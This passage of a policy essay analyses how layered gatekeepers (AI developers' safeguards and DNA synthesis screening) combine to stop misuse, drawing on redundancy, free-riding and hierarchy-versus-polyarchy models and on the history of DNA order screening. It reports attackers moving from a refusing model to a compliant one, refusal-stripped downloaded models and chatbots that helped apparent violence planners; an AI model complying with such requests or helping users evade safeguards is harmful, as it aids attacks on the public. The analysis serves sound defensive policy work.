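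In *Federalist* 51, Madison explains why officials would use the checks they are given. Officials in each branch need both the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so, or as he put it, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He thought a constitution has to work even when some officials are wicked, and that self-interest is more dependable than virtue. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers loses some of his own. For the same reason, Madison wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and pay.

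X's safety staff had a motive to object to Grok's images but could not stop them, and Apple, which could have removed the app, had no obvious motive to do so. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. It depended on the company's character, since no outside body had both the power to enforce it and something to gain from doing so.

### From tyranny to reliability

Madison worried about governments that do too much, but defenses against misuse often fail because somebody does too little. Separation of powers makes action harder because several bodies have to agree. That helps when the dangerous action is releasing a model, since each body has a chance to stop it, but it hinders when safety requires quick action. For example, Musk could have switched off Grok's image editing on the first day without asking anyone.

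Institutions with rival motives are also better at resisting self-interest than at correcting mistakes. If an executive weakens a safeguard to win users, an institution that would suffer from the result has a reason to object. But ambition gives people no reason to challenge a belief they share, and before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator shared such a belief with the industry it oversaw. Madison's argument therefore applies well to rushed launches, budget cuts and executive orders, but poorly to blind spots from a shared method.

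Gatekeepers also do not compete with each other for power the way branches of government do. A DNA company does not want to take over the developer's job, and it loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away. It needs some other reason to be strict, such as the law, the risk of a lawsuit or concern for its reputation.

Even in government, the rivalry between branches can disappear. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians came to identify with their party more than with their branch. When one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, its legislators gain little by resisting a president whose success helps them win elections, so the checks weaken. They grow stronger again when control is divided, even though the constitution has not changed. One remedy Levinson and Pildes consider is giving the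 opposition party more power to scrutinize the government.

The evidence for this is mixed. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress held high-profile investigations of the executive about as often when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) found that divided control did increase investigations in the House of Representatives. X and xAI were a clearer case of shared control than either house of Congress, because the same man controlled both companies and wanted Grok to grow. Although they had different names, staffs and legal duties, anyone who counted them as two independent gatekeepers would have overestimated the protection.

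Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, argues in *Optimal Abuse of Power* (2015) that a sensible government accepts some abuse of power because checks also have drawbacks. Supervision costs money, blocks some good decisions and gives power to supervisors, who may abuse it too. At some point, preventing one more abuse does more harm than the abuse itself would. His main example is the American administrative agency. Many agencies write rules, prosecute violations and judge cases, the combination that Montesquieu condemned, and Vermeule thinks their architects knowingly accepted some abuse so that the agencies could act.

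On this reasoning, a developer should probably be free to update its classifiers without outside permission, because attackers keep finding new tricks and benefit from slow repairs. A burdensome outside check is easier to justify for the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading, whereas X can switch off a feature. But that check may also create a new danger. Vermeule warns in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) that a precaution against one danger can increase another, and Anthropic made the same kind of argument against pausing alone. Whether Anthropic was right depends on what its rivals would have done during a pause, and there is no record of that because no pause took place.

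## Does duplication make public organizations more reliable?

A government that adds a second gatekeeper pays two organizations to stop the same person. For much of the twentieth century, American experts on public administration considered this wasteful. They wanted each job to belong to one agency, with a clear line of command. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, whose planning and budgeting system aimed to remove duplication from the Pentagon.

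The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this view in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other parts of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are full of redundancy, meaning more than one part can do the same job.

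He took the theory from engineers, and especially from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. A process with ten steps, each of which works 99% of the time, succeeds only about 90% of the time. An engineer can try to make every step nearly perfect or can give each step a spare, which usually costs less. With independent spares, the process succeeds 99.9% of the time.

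Landau also argued that organizations need overlap to discover their mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that nobody could detect errors in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". For example, if a single office estimates how dangerous an AI model is, nobody has a second estimate to check it against. Landau thought managers who settle on one solution too early often don't know enough to choose, so the money they save is a false economy.

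### Useful and wasteful overlap

Landau showed that overlap can be useful, but much of the overlap in government has other origins. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort the military's duplicates by whether the units are alike and whether one success is enough:

| | One success is enough | Every unit's output counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical units** | True redundancy, such as parallel communication lines | Expanded capacity, such as more armored divisions |
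| **Different units** | Mission overlap, such as nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | Portfolio diversification, such as fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns defending the same cities |

Mission overlap is the closest description of an AI developer and a DNA company, because they work differently and it is enough for either one to stop Carr.

Blanken and Lepore also describe duplicates that exist because agencies want bigger budgets or politicians want jobs for their voters. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general thought the two were about as different as a Ford and a Chevrolet. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choices between weapons. Even if a Navy missile could destroy a target more cheaply than Army artillery, a self-interested Army chief would recommend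 the artillery.

Congress also creates overlap. Its 2010 financial reform added new agencies to the existing ones, even though critics had partly blamed overlapping regulators for the financial crisis. Its health care reform that year kept most existing programs and added new ones. The number of agencies working on a problem is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone designed them to back each other up.

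### Buses and trains

Jonathan Bendor, also a political scientist, tested Landau's idea on public transit. He wrote one volume of *Redundancy in public transit* (Landau, Chisholm and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Department of Transportation, and developed the argument in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985).

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail district ran overlapping services. *Redundancy in Public Transit* found that the two together were more reliable than either alone. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. But the organizations were almost completely independent, so a failure at one did not impair the other, and commuters were stranded only if both failed.

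The same overlap helped after the 1989 earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. According to Access Magazine's *Redundancy*, drivers took other bridges and many commuters switched to the trains, which ran through a tube under the bay with a great deal of unused capacity. That spare capacity might have seemed wasteful before the earthquake.

In Washington, D.C., a single agency ran both buses and trains. It was more reliable than Bendor had expected, mostly because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its top managers seem to have thought their real mission was to finish the rail system, and they neglected the aging buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although dropping bus routes that ran parallel to the trains saved several million dollars a year.

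In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies proposed rival transit plans. Their rivalry gave the state legislature time to think and made it harder for anyone to fix the outcome in advance. No participant had imagined the final design at the start. The competition also became too personal, a problem Bendor thought formal rules of procedure could reduce.

These cases also suggest when overlap is politically possible. The Bay Area's bus and rail agencies were separate public districts with their own boards, so neither could absorb the other. In Minneapolis-St. Paul, the legislature was willing to hear both rivals. Where one official controls all the agencies and has to find savings, the duplicate is an obvious thing to cut. Duplicate teams inside an AI company are vulnerable for the same reason.

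Bendor's evidence is valuable because he looked at actual failures in public organizations. But he studied only three cases, and the cities differed in much more than the structure of their agencies. There was also no attacker looking for a day when both the buses and the trains would be down.

### NASA and the *Challenger* launch

Landau mostly considered one kind of failure, in which a job doesn't get done. Larry Heimann pointed out in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) that an agency such as NASA can fail in two ways, by launching an unsafe spacecraft or by holding back a safe one. In misuse defense, the equivalents are failing to detect misuse and raising a false alarm.

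Different structures prevent agencies from approving unsafe launches and from stopping safe ones. If several offices must all approve a launch, an unsafe one has to get past each of them, but any office can also stop a safe one by mistake. If one office's approval is enough, safe launches are rarely stopped, but unsafe ones go ahead more often. Adding an office can therefore make an agency more reliable in one respect and less reliable in the other, depending on whether the new office can veto a launch or approve one on its own.

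Heimann argued that political pressure affects which error an agency tries to avoid. A delayed launch is obvious and costs money immediately, while an unsafe launch that goes well looks like a success. Managers therefore have reason to remove checks that cause delays when budgets are tight or the schedule is full, and to add them after a disaster.

NASA went through both phases. By January 1986, when the *Challenger* broke apart and its crew of seven died, NASA had cut its safety and quality staff and promised far more shuttle flights than it was managing. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's procedures required Thiokol's approval, so Thiokol alone could formally have stopped the launch. Its managers at first supported their engineers but then changed their minds.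 The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that they did so at the urging of NASA, a major customer they wanted to accommodate. NASA did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years.

Thiokol was a separate company with a formal veto over the launch, but NASA was its customer. A DNA company is in a similar position when a valuable customer places a questionable order. Because the veto stayed in the rules throughout, an outsider who read only NASA's procedures would have thought the launch was better protected than it was.

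### When agencies rely on each other

Unlike mechanical spares, people can know that they are backups. Michael Ting included this awareness in a game-theoretic model in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). In the model, a principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy views and choose what to do or how hard to work.

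Suppose a government wants someone to stop people like Carr, and checking customers is expensive. A company that cares about this almost as much as the government does would check thoroughly if it were the only defense. If it learns that another organization is also checking, it can save money by checking less and hope the other one catches them. If both reason this way, two gatekeepers may protect the public less than one would. A company that cares little about the problem has little checking to cut back, so a second gatekeeper is more likely to help.

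Ting finds that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies don't share her goals. It helps less if even one agency's preferences are fairly close to hers, and in that case several agencies may do worse than one. She also may not need a second agency if she can take the job away from the first. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper, also finds that free riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, even if the extra units cost nothing.

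Adding layers makes a defense less reliable only if it greatly reduces the effort each layer makes. If one layer misses 10% of attempts, two independent layers do worse only if each misses more than about 32%, and three do worse only if each misses more than 46%. Shared causes of failure would lower these thresholds, but a gatekeeper that relaxes slightly because others are also watching does not cancel the benefit of adding them.

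The models also assume that each agency knows roughly what the others are doing. A DNA company that doesn't know how strict the chatbot's developer is may be unwilling to rely on that developer.

### Three ways that extra protection can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make the facilities less secure.

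Adding a component can create a new way for the whole system to fail at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of jet engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine also failed on 10% of flights, an unrealistically high rate that makes the arithmetic easy, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of flights. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5% and with four to 15.1%. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines. Adding guards at a nuclear plant carries a similar risk, because one of them may secretly work for terrorists.

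This danger depends on whether one unit can damage the others. A corrupt employee at a DNA company can approve Carr's order, but he can't switch off the chatbot's classifiers, so separate institutions are less exposed than guards in a single force. The danger returns if an institution needs access to another's secrets to do its job. For example, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company is one more person who could steal the model.

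Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people or organizations become less reliable because they expect others to do the work. He illustrated this with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviewing it. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that each reviewer was less careful because there were so many, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the mistake.

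The third reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel better protected take greater risks. Sagan's example is again the *Challenger*. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint that failed. The second was supposed to hold if the first leaked, but the cold had stiffened both. The night before the launch, a NASA official had reminded Thiokol's managers of the backup ring, and all four senior managers then dropped their support for a delay.

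There are two alternatives to Sagan's explanation. Many people, including Heimann in part, blame pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their rules, but that the rules had gradually changed so that warning signs counted as acceptable. Sagan objected that NASA had openly discussed the cold that night, and that Vaughan couldn't explain why nobody insisted on more time. His own account explains the managers' change of mind well, but it doesn't rule out the others. The backup ring gave people a reason to believe that launching was safe, and people under pressure to launch would welcome such a reason.

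An AI developer would overcompensate if it released a riskier model because it trusted DNA companies to stop anyone who misused it.

### How much do guards shirk?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other but showed that Sagan's result depends on an arbitrary choice. Sagan subtracted 15 points from each guard's effectiveness for every guard added. Bunn asked what would happen if each guard lost 15% of his remaining effectiveness instead, or only 5%. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack and guards succeed or fail independently, the whole force is this effective:

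| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition removes 15% | Each addition removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | more than 99% |

A manager should stop at two guards under Sagan's assumption, but ten guards provide excellent protection under Bunn's mildest one. Bunn thought it more plausible that effectiveness shrinks by a percentage with each added guard, since many facilities have large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. But he admitted that no public data showed how effectiveness actually changes with the number of guards.

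Additional guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. With more guards, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. If three attackers arrive, one traitor is a disaster in a force of five but may not matter much in a force of twenty. Gatekeepers might encourage each other in the same way. For example, a DNA company may be more willing to refuse a customer if it knows its competitors will refuse him too.

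Carroll (2004) made a different criticism in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*. Designers add a backup assuming that people will use it as intended, but operators adapt to it in ways the designers didn't foresee. Carroll therefore wanted facilities to combine technical design with clear accountability, a culture of safety, and learning from experience. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether a government should add another gatekeeper.

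### A simulation of Sagan's argument

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a guard force to test Sagan's three reasons and reports support for two of them, common-mode failure and shirking. The conference version includes the equations, so readers can see how far the results depend on the model's assumptions.

The simulation begins with eight guards at facilities that need ten. Managers notice the gap after a delay and keep hiring until they feel secure. With no other effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

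To model common-mode failure, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers can properly supervise only 10 guards. If the force grows to 12, the chance that a given guard is an infiltrator rises from 0.05% to 1%. A single infiltrator would eventually make the attackers eleven times as powerful. Security improves at first but falls before reaching its target, and managers respond by hiring even more guards. Hiring backfires because supervision doesn't keep up with it, so Ghaffarzadegan recommends expanding the two together.

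To model shirking, he assumed that each guard is 70% as effective when the force is 1.2 times the normal size, and 55% as effective when it is at least twice the normal size. Under these assumptions, shirking alone wastes money but does not make the system backfire in the long run, because effectiveness never falls to zero and managers can compensate by hiring more guards. Shirking also makes infiltration worse, since a less effective force needs more guards.

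That conclusion is a little too reassuring. By Ghaffarzadegan's own numbers, ten guards do the work of ten, but 12 do the work of only 8.4. The simulated managers get past this dip only because they keep adding guards until they have about 18. A government that adds only one more gatekeeper could remain in the dip.

Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either. Managers opened additional dangerous facilities when they felt secure and cut back when they felt insecure, so security stayed near an acceptable level. But over a longer period, the growing number of facilities used up the safety margin, and a small amount of infiltration could then start a collapse. This happened whether the terrorists started out strong or weak, although it took longer when they were weaker.

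### Measurements and models

Of these works, only Bendor's compared how often overlapping and unified organizations actually failed. Heimann and Sagan studied decisions at NASA, but one launch can't show how often a structure fails. Ting's and Ghaffarzadegan's results follow from their assumptions. Nobody had measured the quantities that matter most, such as how much an agency reduces its effort when another joins it.

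Psychologists have measured something similar in individuals. In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, as did 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. If everyone in such a group acted independently, the extra bystanders would not have changed the chance that at least one person helped, which would be about 85% in all three situations. Organizations may do better than these students because they have staff whose job is to respond, or worse because they lose customers by responding.

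Bunn proposed filling the gap with exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a facility, with the size of the guard force varying between exercises. He noted that guards in an exercise know they are being watched, which probably makes them shirk less than usual. Tests of misuse defenses can avoid this problem, because a tester can send a DNA company an order that looks like a real customer's.

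The new American rules on DNA screening may also provide some evidence when they take full effect in October 2027. If AI developers then relax their own biological safeguards, that would suggest shirking or overcompensation. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes in the same months, including changes to the models.

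## Must every gatekeeper approve, or is one approval enough?

Another gatekeeper makes things harder for Carr if one refusal ends his attempt, but easier if he can take the same request elsewhere. Heimann drew this distinction for NASA's launch offices, but the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz had already put it into a general model. They wanted to compare centralized economies with markets, where an inventor rejected by one firm can try another.

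### Two ways to combine fallible decisions

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, model screeners who can't always tell good projects from bad ones. A screener approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. In the case of AI misuse, the good projects are legitimate requests and the bad ones are harmful attempts. So p₂ is the miss rate, and 1 − p₁ is the share of legitimate requests that the screener wrongly blocks.

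In a hierarchy, the first screener forwards only the projects he approves, and a project goes ahead only if every later screener approves it too. In a polyarchy, a project that one screener rejects goes to another, and a single approval is enough. If n screeners each approve a certain kind of project with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that it goes ahead is

hierarchy: pⁿ

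polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The polyarchy formula follows from the fact that a project fails only if all n screeners reject it.

Suppose each gatekeeper approves 10% of harmful requests and 95% of legitimate ones. Three of them can produce very different results:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 10% | 95% |
| Three, and all must approve (hierarchy) | 0.1% | 85.7% |
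| Three, and two must approve (committee) | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| Three, and one approval is enough (polyarchy) | 27.1% | 99.99% |

A polyarchy approves more of everything, good and bad, so neither arrangement is always better. Let α be the share of requests that are legitimate, G the gain from approving a legitimate request and L the loss from approving a harmful one. With two screeners, the polyarchy does better if

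α × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) × L × p₂(1 − p₂)

If there are as many good projects as bad ones and the stakes are equal, this reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1. Sah (1991) explains the intuition in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*. It is better to let a second screener approve projects the first rejected when screeners mostly err by rejecting good projects, and better to require both approvals when they mostly err by approving bad ones.

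Nearly all requests to AI models and orders for DNA are legitimate, but a harmful one can do enormous damage. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. The gatekeepers in the example should then form a hierarchy if approving a harmful request does society more than about 5,300 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Help making a pathogen would easily meet that condition, while help writing a spam email probably would not.

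Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favoring polyarchy were more plausible for an economy. But they assumed that screeners are less likely to approve worse projects, so the most disastrous ones rarely get through. That assumption is doubtful for misuse, because people with the most dangerous plans have the most reason to make them look harmless.

### Committees and the cost of checking

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all n members examine every project and at least k of them must approve it. The approval rules of a hierarchy and a polyarchy are the two extremes, k = n and k = 1. Requiring a majority is best if members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and the average project breaks even. The worse the projects are overall, the more votes the committee should require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal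 organizational architectures* (2001), concludes that using either extreme usually involves some inefficiency.

In the example, the two-out-of-three committee beats a single gatekeeper on both counts. But every member has to see the same request, and someone has to count the votes. A developer can easily have three of its own classifiers vote on a message, but three rival developers would have to send each other their users' messages. Separate institutions could more realistically vote on rare decisions, such as whether to release a model.

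The 1988 paper also counts the cost of screening. A committee of three always makes three checks. A hierarchy stops at the first refusal and a polyarchy at the first approval, so the average number of checks is

hierarchy: (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

polyarchy: (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

A legitimate request in the example takes an average of about 2.85 checks in the hierarchy and 1.05 in the polyarchy. Since nearly all requests are legitimate, the hierarchy does almost as much work as the committee, and it is slower because its members check one after another. Sah and Stiglitz found that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when checks are expensive or most projects are good.

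### Where a new institution is added

Defenses against misuse combine both arrangements. Carr needs advice and DNA, so the AI layer and the DNA layer form a hierarchy. But any developer can give him the advice and any synthesis company can sell him the DNA, so the firms within each layer form a polyarchy. If he tries every firm, the share of harmful attempts that succeed is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ᴸ

where m is the number of firms in each layer and L is the number of layers. With p at 10%, the results are:

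| Firms in each layer | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 42.4% | 27.6% |

With one developer and one synthesis company, 1% of harmful attempts get through. With three of each, 7.3% get through, even though every firm is just as careful as before. Adding a third layer of three firms brings the total to nine institutions and lowers the figure to 2%, which is still twice the risk with the original two institutions. An added institution therefore reduces risk if it forms a new layer, but increases it if it gives attackers another way through an existing layer.

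Legitimate users benefit from the additional firms. About 90% of their requests succeed with one firm in each of two layers, compared with 99.97% with three in each. A government that welcomes new firms into a layer may need to compensate by making each firm stricter, but this isn't an argument for monopoly, because competition has other advantages, such as lower prices.

The calculation assumes that Carr can't bypass a layer. If he can get the same advice from a textbook, or from a downloaded model altered to never refuse, the AI layer in effect approves 100% of his attempts, and only the DNA layer can stop him.

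### Do refused people try another firm?

Some people who try to misuse AI carry on after a model refuses to help. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later gave it status reports describing a much broader program. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes online activity consistent with some of the tactics in those reports. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from the security research group Cisco Talos, mentions an attacker who switched from a model that had refused to one that complied.

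These cases prove that switching happens, but they can't show how common it is, because a company rarely learns what people do after it refuses them, and people who give up leave no evidence that they did. Carr may be more easily discouraged than a government employee whose job is to run a campaign. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits for people who would give up before trying every firm.

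Switching helps an attacker most when firms differ in strictness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the strength of safeguards differs greatly between leading developers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found similar differences when it tested how ten leading chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Anyone who tried three of them would therefore have found at least one that usually helped.

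Suppose two developers each approve only 1% of harmful requests, but a third approves 50%. Someone who tries all three has a 51% chance of success. If the two careful developers halve their approval rates, that chance drops only to 50.5%. If the careless developer instead cuts its rate to 5%, the chance drops to 6.9%. Improving the best safeguards therefore protects the public much less than it seems to while a comparable model with weak safeguards is available.

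### When gatekeepers make the same mistakes

The formulas assume that gatekeepers make mistakes independently. Correlated mistakes weaken a hierarchy but strengthen a polyarchy. If rival developers all look for the same signs, a request that one has caught will probably fail at the others too, so Carr gains little by trying them.

The earlier example of crude and subtle attempts shows how large this effect can be. Each gatekeeper still misses 10% of attempts overall, nearly all of them subtle ones:

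| Three gatekeepers | Independent mistakes | Same attempts hard for all |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Polyarchy | 27.1% | 12.7% |

When three such developers are followed by three such synthesis companies, 10.1% of attempts get past both layers if the same attempts are subtle for both. If the overlap between the layers is no larger than chance, 1.6% do, far below the 7.3% for fully independent mistakes. It is therefore best for firms within a layer to share blind spots that differ from those of other layers.

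This limits the case for diverse methods, which protect the public when Carr has to pass every one but can help him when he can choose among them. A developer that uses an unusual classifier may catch attempts that its rivals miss, but Carr can take those attempts to the rivals. He may also be able to use that developer for requests that the others refuse.

Firms with the same blind spots are only as good as the method they share. If all developers adopt the same poor classifier, Carr gains nothing by switching between them, but the first one he tries may fail to stop him.

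### Minimum standards and shared refusals

Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to set a minimum standard for every firm in a layer, which improves the weakest firms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes such a standard, built entirely from defenses that some developers already use. It is therefore hard for a company to argue that the standard is technically impossible, though a small company may still find it expensive.

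Sah and Stiglitz also gave a reason not to let each firm set its own standard. In their polyarchy, one firm's choices affect which projects the other sees, and firms that maximize their own profit may not choose the rules that are best for the whole economy. The conflict between private and public interests is sharper with misuse, because a lax developer keeps the customer while the public bears most of the harm. For similar reasons, bond issuers could shop among agencies for a favorable credit rating.

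A minimum standard works only where someone can enforce it. A national rule doesn't bind foreign developers, and no rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If Carr can use even one comparable model outside the rule, the standard may do little more than inconvenience him.

The other remedy is for firms to tell each other about refusals. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a request that a gatekeeper in the example has refused is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as a new one, but the next developer usually can't tell a refused request from a new one. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that if firms label the projects they reject, other firms can apply a stricter rule to those projects.

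Firms can use such a label in different ways. If one refusal binds all three developers, only the first decision counts, so 10% of harmful requests and 95% of legitimate ones succeed, as with a single gatekeeper. Under a milder rule, the other developers check labeled requests more carefully. If they each then approve 2% of the harmful ones and 70% of the legitimate ones, about 13.6% of all harmful requests succeed, half as many as without labels, and 99.6% of all legitimate requests do. The milder rule seems better for most requests, because a mistaken refusal doesn't exclude an innocent person everywhere.

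Developers already exchange some information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the company shared intelligence on malicious operations it had disrupted with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate. Labeling ordinary refusals would go much further. Lists of refused users raise privacy problems, and labeling one account is useless if Carr opens another under a different name.

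### What false alarms cost researchers

Every mandatory gatekeeper blocks some innocent people. In the three-member hierarchy, 14.3% of legitimate requests fail. If the gatekeepers judge each request independently, a scientist who makes ten legitimate requests has a 79% chance that at least one fails.

Each added gatekeeper also blocks far more legitimate requests per harmful one it stops than the gatekeeper before it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a second gatekeeper blocks about 5,300 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. A third blocks about 50,000, because the first two have already stopped most of the harmful requests, while most legitimate ones still reach it. Blocking that many legitimate requests may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but hardly to prevent lesser harms.

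Averages also hide whose legitimate requests are refused. A vaccine researcher may have to ask about the same viruses as Carr and order the same sequences of concern. Similarly, Cisco Talos considers the central challenge for safeguards in computer security to be supporting legitimate research on vulnerabilities without helping attackers. Suppose 95% of legitimate requests are routine and each gatekeeper approves 99% of them, while the other 5% are sensitive and each gatekeeper approves only 19%. Each gatekeeper still approves 95% of legitimate requests overall. Three gatekeepers in a hierarchy then approve 92% of all legitimate requests, compared with 86% if their mistakes were independent, but only 0.7% of the sensitive ones. In a polyarchy, 47% of the sensitive requests would be approved.

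Sah also argued that a long chain of approvals may reject very good ideas if they are unfamiliar, because experts find such ideas hard to judge and hard to explain to each other. His example is the paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes on pricing options, which became a foundation of modern finance. Two journals rejected it before one of them published it. He expected scientists to propose fewer unfamiliar projects if they thought rejection was almost certain. If that happened in biology, a count of refused requests would understate the loss, because it would leave out the experiments nobody proposed. Low odds of success may also discourage attackers, but no one can count the attacks they abandon either.

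Vetting researchers in advance could reduce these burdens by letting gatekeepers treat them more leniently. A virologist could then prove her identity and purpose once instead of arguing with each company. But if every gatekeeper accepts the same credential, a person who obtains it dishonestly gets easier treatment from all of them. The credential is safer if it shortens each gatekeeper's check without replacing it, so that the DNA company, for example, still asks why this laboratory needs this sequence.

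## What has DNA synthesis screening shown?

DNA companies have asked their customers that kind of question for roughly twenty years. Their screening began long before chatbots, but it is the clearest working example of a defense against AI misuse that AI companies don't run. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American companies and officials responded.

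### Two checks on one order

In sequence screening, software compares each stretch of an order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. It often also compares the proteins the order could encode with those of known pathogens and toxins. Under the method the US government recommended in 2010, the software flags an order if its closest known match comes from a regulated organism. A human expert then decides whether the match matters, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones.

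Customer screening checks who is buying the DNA. Epstein and colleagues report that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium ask customers for their institution, shipping address, phone number and email address, and check names against government lists. Customers who want DNA from a regulated pathogen must also explain what they will use it for. Members promise to supply such DNA only to laboratories doing genuine research.

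The supplier is responsible for both checks but often gets its screening software from someone else. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists three free tools (Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano) as well as commercial ones. SecureDNA compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

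The two checks are less independent than they look. A supplier may confirm every customer's identity, but it usually investigates a customer's purpose only after the sequence check flags the order. If the software misses Carr's order, nobody asks him what it is for.

### Voluntary screening

Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first companies to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with a database of regulated pathogens. Many of its competitors did no screening. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, deliberately harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London.

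That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They also hoped for sensible regulation before anything went wrong, because they feared hastily written laws. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 the industry had what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war". An association founded by five German firms wanted human experts to review matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed an automatic check against a preselected list, which would have been faster, cheaper and less thorough. Critics pointed out that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies dropped the proposal within months. In November they helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review. Competition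 could easily have favored the cheaper standard, but the stricter one prevailed, partly because critics could compare the proposal with stricter methods already in use.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report found that compliance was widespread, but Hopkins notes that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent in 2024. Screening had also become a larger part of a supplier's costs, because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of having experts review alarms did not. In 2023, the department revised its guidance, reducing the length of sequence that suppliers should check from 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to 50 and adding dangerous sequences from organisms that no law regulates.

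### The 2024 framework and the change of president

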